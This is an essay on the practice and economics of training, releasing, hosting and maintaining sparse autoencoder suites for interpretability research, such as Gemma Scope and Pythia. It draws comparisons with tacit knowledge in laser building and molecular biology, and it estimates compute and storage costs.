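In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what the written sources left out. A laser's circuit diagram shows that the capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how long the lead can be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead to the electrode. The laser would then fail, because a long lead has a high inductance, which slows the pulse. Someone who had visited a working laser would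 build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Builders also needed to know what they could safely ignore. One laboratory received the equations for a set of curved electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that talking to one another could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. People who retrain an SAE from a paper have the same difficulty, since they can't tell from a list of settings which ones must be exact. Lieberum and colleagues helped by explaining what goes wrong if the bandwidth is too narrow or too wide.

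Some of the scientists withheld information, which weakens the study as evidence for tacit knowledge. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles always contained enough to prove it had built the laser, but never enough for anyone else to build one. Another scientist claimed to have told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some of the failures could therefore have come from secrecy rather than from know-how that nobody could write down. Collins also says that the new experimental field he chose probably suited his argument unusually well.

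Training code makes the comparison with AI less direct. A script contains steps that its author never thought to mention, so copying it also copies the equivalent of the short lead. A good written description can sometimes be enough too, since the OpenFold team wrote its own training code for AlphaFold 2 from one. But personal contact still matters. Outsiders had to contact the teams privately to learn which software environment was correct for Pythia and that the Gemma Scope SAEs shared a seed, although each detail would have fitted in one line of a model card.

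A skill concentrated in one place can spread very slowly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western laboratories did not successfully repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

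The laser study also gives some support to the view that downloading is fine. Three of the seven British laboratories mainly wanted the beam for other experiments, and one laboratory bought a commercial laser after its own attempt failed. A laboratory that mainly wants the beam loses little by buying a laser, provided it can measure whether the beam is good enough.

### From plasmid preparations to kits

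It became normal for molecular biologists to buy kits for a routine task, extracting plasmids from the bacteria that carry them. Jordan and Lynch (1992), in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, studied this task when manuals described a standard method and suppliers had begun to sell kits. Senior scientists found it such a chore that they gave it to juniors, yet laboratories and individuals all did it differently.

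*The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, a newsletter's summary of their chapter, describes how Edward, a new postdoctoral researcher, struggled with the procedure. He asked his nine colleagues to show him how they did it and found that each used a different method, and that none followed the published one exactly. They all insisted that their way worked but couldn't give him a sensible reason for the differences. Eventually Edward's preparations began to work too, though as far as he could tell he was doing nothing differently.

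In another case, the head of a laboratory ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly, and the results became acceptable. The group then discovered that one technician had been leaving out two steps without realising it. The technician's results were "superb", and the shorter version took two hours instead of three. The rest of the laboratory adopted it and was still teaching it to newcomers after the technician left.

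According to Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, people in molecular biology widely understand that written protocols do not describe exactly what practitioners do.

Kits have since become standard. *Techniques in Molecular Biology*, a university handout, calls purification with their resins the most used method today. In *Lab 5*, a set of course notes, students use a commercial kit "due to time constraints", though the notes still explain how the DNA sticks to a resin and how the final liquid washes it off. Those students probably need much less of the feel for the procedure that Edward took so long to acquire.

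This supports the case for specialization, but a kit is more like a training library than like a downloaded SAE. A student with a kit still carries out the preparation and sees when it fails. Downloading an SAE is closer to ordering the finished plasmid from Addgene.

Biologists can also check a plasmid without knowing how it was purified, for example by comparing its DNA sequence with the expected one. An SAE's dictionary has no expected answer to compare it with. Anyone can measure L0 and delta loss, but good values don't rule out absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had to design a test to measure. Losing the skill of making plasmids is therefore safer than losing the skill of making SAEs, at least until there are better tests.

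As the technician's shortcut shows, some of what experienced people know is only habit. Gemma Scope, for example, rescaled decoder directions, but SAEs trained without this step reconstructed activations equally well. A newcomer might lose nothing by never learning the step, but finding that out required training SAEs without it.

### Training SAEs for GPT-2 small

One group left a fairly full record of what it learned by training SAEs. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each, along with the training code and curves. The post explains the methods and difficulties informally, and readers then publicly identified several problems.

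The main difficulty was avoiding dead latents and dense ones at the same time, which Bloom writes used to feel like "a bit of an art form". Dense latents fire on more than one token in a hundred, or even one in ten. Lowering the sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but encourages dense ones. Dense latents are hard to interpret but greatly improve reconstruction, and in earlier runs they had made the summary statistics look deceptively good.

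Researchers can write down some of that art. Bloom recommends plotting how often each latent fires and provides a diagram of what to look for. In a good SAE, most latents fire on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 tokens, and the plot shows dead latents at the low end and dense ones at the high end. Someone who has never trained an SAE can make the same plot for a downloaded one.

Researchers don't always follow written advice, though. Anthropic had recommended starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, a central point less affected by outliers than the mean is. Bloom's group had not done this, and the step seemed obvious only in retrospect. Like the laser builders, they had the instruction but no way of knowing how much it mattered.

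They also introduced a bug despite their experience. They used ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents by training them to reconstruct the part of the activation that the SAE misses. If $z$ is a latent's value before the activation function, the term should use $e^z$, but the code used $e^{\text{ReLU}(z)}$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A dead latent's $z$ is negative, so the code returned $e^0 = 1$ for every dead latent. For $z = -0.5$ and $z = -3$, the correct values are about 0.61 and 0.05, but the code gave 1 for both. Small changes in $z$ had no effect, so the encoder got no gradient to revive the latent.

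Bloom had given ghost gradients much of the credit for the small number of dead latents in the SAEs, but further runs showed that the smaller dictionary explained much of the improvement. The SAEs were still quite good, but the people who trained them had missed the mistake. A reader pointed it out within a day, using the training code Bloom had published. It would have been very hard to find from the weights alone.

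Another reader, who also trained SAEs, tested two of Bloom's and got much worse reconstruction than the post reported. The reader thought a bug was equally likely on either side. They considered padding tokens, the choice of text and the handling of the decoder bias before Logan Riggs, another researcher, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, but the reader had used longer ones, and reconstruction became markedly worse beyond that length. A likely reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text, and the SAEs were not trained on activations from later positions.

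Anyone who could load the SAEs and run them on a long text could have measured this failure. But the reader had another set of SAEs, trained on Pythia 70M, that showed no such drop, which helped narrow down the explanation. A beginner who got the same bad numbers might well have assumed the mistake was theirs and said nothing.

One useful objection also required only general knowledge of language models, not experience training SAEs. Bloom had called the reconstruction scores pretty good because substituting an SAE's output for GPT-2's activations raised the loss from 3.3 to at most 3.6. A commenter pointed out that on the Pile a gap of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B. The comparison is loose because the text and tokenizers differ, but Bloom agreed that the scores were good only relative to the group's earlier results.

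### What learners practise

Bloom also suggested projects for people who wanted to learn about SAEs. They could study which latents fire together, look for redundant latents in neighbouring layers, or find cases where a latent's strongest examples give a misleading impression of what it does. The last project is good practice in being skeptical of an SAE. But all of the projects start from an SAE that has already been trained, so a newcomer could complete them all without training anything.

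The ARENA course, which teaches technical skills for AI safety research, also uses released suites to teach SAEs. This makes sense for a class with limited time. People who want to learn to train SAEs can use open libraries and tutorials, such as the notebook linked from Gemma Scope 2's page or OpenMOSS's worked example on Pythia 160M.

Running an example that already works teaches people how to use the code but gives them little practice in diagnosing problems. A course could add that practice with little extra work by handing out broken runs. Students might get one SAE trained with far too strong a penalty and another trained with Bloom's ghost-gradient code, then use the curves and histograms to work out what went wrong. Teams that publish suites could help by releasing a few of their failed runs.

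Coding agents could change which skills researchers need to practise, because a researcher whose agent can train an SAE from a paper doesn't need to download one or learn to train one. A demanding test would be to give an agent the Gemma Scope 2 paper without any code and compare the SAEs it trains with the published ones. The agent would have to guess the details of the L0 penalty that the paper leaves out, and it should report those guesses so that the researcher knows the paper didn't specify them. Someone would still have to judge the result, and Bloom's run shows that an SAE can have good statistics even when part of its training code doesn't do what everyone thinks it does.

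### A study that had to train its own

Some research questions can't be answered with standard downloads. Heap, Lawson and two colleagues at the University of Bristol wanted to know whether the usual tests of an SAE can distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one. They needed SAEs trained on models with random weights, which nobody would include in a suite for general use.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), they trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared several versions of the model:

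| Version | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, original embeddings | The same, but kept the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Step 0 | Used the starting weights that EleutherAI had published |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave the model fresh random vectors in place of its tokens |

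A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. A language model was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the latent fired. The score was the AUC.

In the larger models, SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored about as well as those trained on the real model, while the control was near chance. The gap between random and real was wider in the smallest models, such as Pythia 70M. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar, and a subset of the experiments gave similar results with longer training on a billion tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had run a different check, with the random weights in the SAE instead of the language model.

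A random model can still pass along which token it received. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires only on "river", which is easy to explain but says nothing about what training taught the model. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

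$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those latents represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction because the meaningless control had high entropy throughout.

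The result weakens the idea that users can rely on standard scores instead of experience, though experienced people who looked only at those scores could be misled too. A control experiment exposed the problem, and running it required the ability to train SAEs.

However, it based its training code on an earlier project by Belrose and colleagues and used Pythia's public weights, including the step-0 checkpoints, so it did not have to start from nothing. Researchers can realistically maintain their training skills this way, by training the part they are studying and downloading the rest. Malik and colleagues similarly advise PPO users to copy a reward model's recipe instead of its weights.

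### How to measure a loss of skill

All of this evidence comes from individual cases and comparisons with other sciences. None of it measures how well people who only download SAEs can judge them, but an experiment could.

Researchers could recruit students who know some machine learning but have never trained an SAE, and randomly divide them into three groups with equal study time. One group would only analyse published SAEs. A second would spend half its time training SAEs on a small model. The third would analyse published SAEs using a written checklist that included Bloom's histogram, a test on long texts and the entropy measure. Every student would then examine the same 20 unfamiliar SAEs and decide which were fit to use. Ten of the SAEs would have faults, such as too many dense latents, a label that names the wrong layer, or training on a randomized model.

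Suppose the students who only analysed SAEs averaged 12 of the 20 right, those who had trained some averaged 14, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 3. About 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. Computing would cost about $260 for 35 students to do five training runs each, assuming three hours per run, about what Bloom's SAEs took, and the post's estimate of $10 for 20 hours.

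The checklist group's results matter most for deciding what to do. If its members did as well as the students who had trained SAEs, publishers could make up for much of the lost experience with better documentation. If they did clearly worse, courses should include training SAEs even when a good suite is available. Asking participants to train a working SAE on an unfamiliar model would also test whether they could do what Heap and colleagues did.

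A trial lasting a few weeks can't show whether know-how gradually concentrates in a few teams. To track that, someone could use each year's SAE papers to count the groups that trained at least one SAE, noting which had also published a major suite. A fall in the share of papers that train their own SAEs would not be alarming by itself if the number of independent groups held steady. A fall in that number would be more worrying, because those groups are best placed to check a suite by training another.

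## Who pays for training, hosting and upkeep

A student can train an SAE for GPT-2 small with a dollar or two of rented compute. A suite like Gemma Scope probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, and after release someone still has to store the files, answer questions and correct mistakes.

### Gemma Scope's compute

Lieberum and colleagues give no price, but they report using more than 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The usual estimate for GPT-3 is $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took at least $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. An Nvidia A100, the processor that trained Pythia, has a peak speed of $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it runs at 40% of that speed, the job takes

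$$\frac{6.3 \times 10^{22}}{0.4 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 140{,}000 \text{ A100-hours}.$$

This is only a conversion, because Google DeepMind trained on its own TPU processors. It also used 32-bit precision, which the A100 handles at no more than half its peak speed, so an outsider who kept that precision would need about twice as many hours.

The reported total can be checked by estimating the compute for each SAE in the suite. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and an SAE with $M$ latents and input width $n$ has roughly $2nM$ parameters, so a run on $T$ tokens takes about $12nMT$ operations. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, where $n$ is 3,584 and $T$ is 8 billion, that is $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 100 A100-hours. Adding up the whole suite this way, with five sparsity levels for each SAE, gives about $6 \times 10^{22}$.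 This is so close to the reported total that the total probably leaves out most of the tuning and discarded runs.

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. Training one model of each size took 136,070 A100-hours, which implies a rental price of about $2.90 an hour, or $1.50 if the estimate covered both copies of the suite for each seed. At those rates, Gemma Scope's compute would have cost between $210,000 and $410,000. These are 2023 prices and exclude salaries. The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors, whose time may well have cost more than the compute.

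### Storing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues stored 8 billion activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each activation has 3,584 numbers at four bytes per number, so the total is 115 terabytes, or 104 tebibytes, in line with their figure of about 100. For the whole project they stored about 20 pebibytes, or 22.5 petabytes. McDougall and colleagues report about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, almost five times as much.

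Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists private storage for as little as $12 per terabyte per month, for customers with more than 500 terabytes. At that price, storing the first suite's activations would cost $270,000 a month, and storing the second's would cost $1.3 million. Google has its own disks and surely pays much less, but an outsider who copied the method could spend more on storage than on training.

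Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than regenerating them, and they expect this to hold in general. At the prices used here, however, storing 115 terabytes on Hugging Face for ten days would cost about $600, while rerunning Gemma 2 9B up to layer 20 would take roughly 150 A100-hours, or $225 to $435. A group that rents its equipment should compare these costs before copying Google's pipeline. The pipeline also needs fast disks, because training a single SAE on the 9B model without waiting for data requires reading more than a gibibyte per second.

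Training SAEs as a suite can be much cheaper per SAE than training them separately. A group that trains a single SAE has to run the language model over billions of tokens just for that SAE, which can cost more than training the SAE. A laboratory that trains a suite can save activations from all 126 sites of the 9B model in one pass and reuse them for SAEs of every width and sparsity.

### Larger and smaller bills

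Biderman and colleagues put Pythia's total at 544,280 A100-hours, which is 136,070 multiplied by four because they trained two copies of the suite twice each. The true figure is probably higher, because the first version ran more slowly without Flash Attention. Retraining the suite to make its settings consistent took 272,140 of those hours, or between $410,000 and $790,000, which few sponsors would pay for a correction.

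Stability AI, best known for image generation, provided the compute to train the Pythia models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided some of the compute for evaluation. Biderman and colleagues decided against training with several seeds because it would have been "ruinously expensive". The 12B model alone took 72,300 GPU-hours, so nine more runs would have taken about 650,000, more than the whole project used. A run at 410M, the largest size in PolyPythias, takes 2,540 GPU-hours.

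The estimates below use the same assumptions. The Llama 3.1 8B row covers the SAE that another group trained even though Llama Scope was available, and it includes running the whole language model over the training text. The reward model row assumes responses of 1,000 tokens.

| Training | A100-hours | Estimated rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, both versions | 544,280 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Gemma Scope | 140,000 | $210,000–410,000 |
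| One SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, 262,144 latents, 22 billion tokens | 1,400 | $2,100–4,100 |
| One SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 latents, 8 billion tokens | 250 | $375–725 |
| An 8B reward model on Skywork's 82,000 pairs, two epochs | 35 | $50–100 |

Skywork's reward model is cheap to train because it learns from so little text. Collecting and filtering the preference data costs far more than the training run, so other teams probably save more money by reusing Skywork's data than by reusing its weights.

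### When a release pays for itself

Suppose $n$ groups would each have spent $C$ on training the same artifact. If one of them trains it and publishes the result, the other $n - 1$ save their training runs, but someone has to pay for documentation ($D$), hosting ($H$) and support ($U$):

$$\text{saving} = (n - 1)\,C - (D + H + U).$$

The release breaks even when the number of groups using it, including the one that trained the model, reaches $n = 1 + (D + H + U)/C$, where $C$ is the training cost and $D + H + U$ is the sum of the other costs. If training costs $300,000 and the other costs total $60,000, $n$ is 1.2, so a second group is enough.

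Hardly anyone would have trained all of Gemma Scope, though. Most groups would have trained only the part they needed. If group $i$ would have spent $c_i$, the saving is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - C - (D + H + U),$$

where the sum includes the publisher. A group that needed only the layer 20 SAE in the table would have used 250 A100-hours. It would take 560 such groups to match the suite's 140,000 hours, before counting any of the other costs.

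Fewer studies are needed to offset the suite's compute if each study is larger. The absorption study measured SAEs of two widths in 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Training them at five sparsity levels would have taken somewhat over 3,000 hours, so about forty studies of that size would offset the suite's compute. But those researchers had limited computing resources and would probably have done a smaller study without Gemma Scope. The main benefit in such cases is research that would not otherwise have happened. The formula leaves out this benefit, as well as the harm when many papers inherit the same defect.

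Download counts are a poor estimate of $n$. An automated test that runs every night on ten fresh machines produces 300 downloads in a month, and a class of 30 students produces at least 30, but none of these downloads replaces a training run. Many others come from people who are just curious or who could never have afforded to train an SAE. Download counts can also be too low, because a group that downloads a suite once and shares it internally counts as one user.

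A publisher could get a better estimate by asking the groups that cite a suite what they would have done without it. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would at least show which groups saved money and which could do something new.

### Free hosting on someone else's terms

Storing the finished weights costs very little. McDougall and colleagues trained more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2. These take up about 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Hugging Face sells extra public storage for $12 per terabyte per month, so storing the suite would cost less than $600 a year. Pythia is bigger because it includes 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models. They take up about 15 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which would cost about $2,200 a year, or more if EleutherAI keeps them in several file formats.

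Free Hugging Face accounts get public storage only on a "best-effort" basis. Paid accounts include a fixed amount, such as 200 terabytes plus one terabyte per member for an Enterprise organisation. Research teams can apply for a grant of extra storage if a paid plan can't cover their needs, but they have to show impact through downloads, citations or similar evidence. This makes it harder to get a grant for a new suite, or for a collection of failed runs that only a few specialists would use. The terms also change, and extra public storage went on sale only in February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026).

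Storage limits can also break citations to specific versions of a file. Old versions of large files count toward an account's quota, and one way to free the space is to compress a repository's whole history into a single commit. Hugging Face warns that this permanently deletes the earlier commits and the old versions of large files. A paper's link to an SAE would then stop working even if it gave the full commit hash. The SAEs that Google withdrew from its 9B repository are still available, but compressing that repository's history would delete them.

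In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's processors. Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue said the aim was to run an independent, neutral platform within Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*.

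Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face popular, since people who download open models need processors to run them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. That implies revenue of about $150 million, so Nvidia is unlikely to be buying the site for its storage fees. Still, Huang made no promise about free storage or keeping old revisions.

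The purchase also isn't complete. Nvidia expects to close it in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. By mid-November Huang had resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Delangue promised to keep supporting open-source AI. Nvidia's board is looking for a permanent successor and doesn't intend to bring Huang back, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*. The successor will decide how to interpret Huang's promises.

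None of this is a reason to expect the files to disappear, but their licences make it easy to prepare in case they do. Google released Gemma Scope under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone redistribute it with credit, and EleutherAI released Pythia under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive. A university library could keep a copy of either on a few hard drives.

### Upkeep

Answering users' questions costs more than storing the files. Suppose a team gets five questions a week and each takes half an hour. That is 130 hours a year, or $13,000 at $100 an hour, more than twenty times the storage bill for Gemma Scope 2. Addgene pays for this kind of work with plasmid fees, but publishers of free SAEs have no such income.

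The work also depends on particular people. Google's card for the 2B repository lists one researcher as the contact. According to the contribution list in Gemma Scope's paper, Senthooran Rajamanoharan led SAE training, Arthur Conmy trained the transcoders and the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model, and Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial. A question about the transcoders could therefore go unanswered if one person changed jobs or had other priorities after DeepMind moved away from basic SAE research.

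A second named contact would help, but a shared address that the team agreed to monitor until a stated date would be better, because users could then plan for the end of support.

Some of the upkeep falls on Neuronpedia. Lieberum and colleagues thank Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges for building the first suite's interactive demo, its latent dashboards and some of the teaching materials. Neuronpedia also hosts the demo for the second suite, though McDougall and colleagues don't say who pays for it. Neuronpedia has pages for 65,536 latents from a single layer 7 SAE. Someone had to run Gemma 2 on a lot of text to find examples of each latent firing, and the site has to keep the results searchable.

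If Neuronpedia closed, users could still load the SAEs, but finding a relevant latent would take much longer, and links to latents in papers would stop working. A grant for Neuronpedia would therefore help users of every suite it hosts. A laboratory that relies on it for a demo could also include a few years of hosting in the release budget.

### What users pay

A large suite can be expensive to use even when the download is free. An SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B has 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model itself. Tracing a computation with all 126 of the 9B model's wide SAEs loaded together takes about 250 gigabytes of memory for the SAEs at 16-bit precision. Together with the language model, they would fill seven 40-gigabyte A100s, the GPUs used to train Pythia. Renting seven for a week would cost between $1,800 and $3,400, several times the cost of training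 one SAE. The smallest SAEs need only about 31 gigabytes for the same sites, so it makes sense to try an idea on them first.

Users also have to accept the terms of the underlying language model. Gemma Scope's licence is permissive, but its SAEs are of little use without Gemma 2, which has a separate, custom licence that a university lawyer would also have to approve. Pythia's licensing is simpler, although its training text has legal problems.

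### Research follows the suites

Free SAEs make some language models much cheaper to study than others. A researcher can start working with Gemma 2 2B the same day, but has to train SAEs or use another method if the chosen model has no released SAEs. Many of the studies that tested SAEs, including the work on absorption, SAEBench and the comparison with plain probes, relied mainly on Gemma 2.

Concentrating on a few models lets researchers build on one another's results and makes a defect found by one group immediately relevant to the rest. But some findings will be specific to Gemma. In SAEBench, for instance, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on the bias-removal test did not appear in Pythia 160M. Researchers who use one model family for nearly everything would often miss such differences.

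Publishers could help by using a little of their compute to train SAEs on other models. One percent of Gemma Scope's compute, about 1,400 A100-hours, would be enough to train five or six SAEs on models of similar size. These wouldn't cover every layer, but they would let people check whether a finding holds outside Gemma. Gemma Scope already has about five sparsity levels at most sites, and the fifth is probably less useful to most users than a first SAE on another model.

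### The laboratory's return

Google gets a lot of research in exchange for its compute. Lieberum and colleagues published a list of problems they hoped outsiders would work on, including detecting jailbreaks, explaining how finetuning changes a model, and testing whether SAEs find the model's true concepts at all. Other funders may pay for such work, as they did for the entity study. If 50 such projects each took half a year of a researcher's time, at $100,000 a year, Google would get $2.5 million of work it did not pay for, at least six times the estimated cost of renting the suite's compute.

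Outsiders also improve the tools. They documented absorption and helped develop the Matryoshka training that Google used in its second suite, so Google got the improvement without paying for all the research behind it.

The public still benefits from the release. The results are available to everyone, including critics of Google's models, and producing them cost outsiders far less than it would have without the suite. Outsiders can do much less with OpenAI's largest SAE, which they can only browse. Google also risked embarrassment, since several of the best-known studies of Gemma Scope report what its SAEs can't do.

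The public's interest differs from Google's mainly in which models get studied. Google chose Gemma, whose weights were already public, rather than Gemini, its commercial flagship. Outsiders can learn a great deal about Gemma but cannot check whether any of it holds for the models most of Google's users rely on. More compute for Gemma would not solve this, but Google could let a few outside researchers run selected experiments on Gemini under supervision, or repeat some of their Gemma experiments on Gemini and publish the results.

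Public and charitable funders can do the most good by paying for things that laboratories have little reason to provide. Extra seeds are a good example, because their main use is to find out which published findings were accidents of one run. Nine more seeds of the layer 20 SAE would take about 900 A100-hours, plus another 150 to generate the activations they share, and would cost roughly $1,600 to $3,000 in total. That is about the computing cost of one of the larger studies, and it would give everyone who uses that layer a way to check their results.
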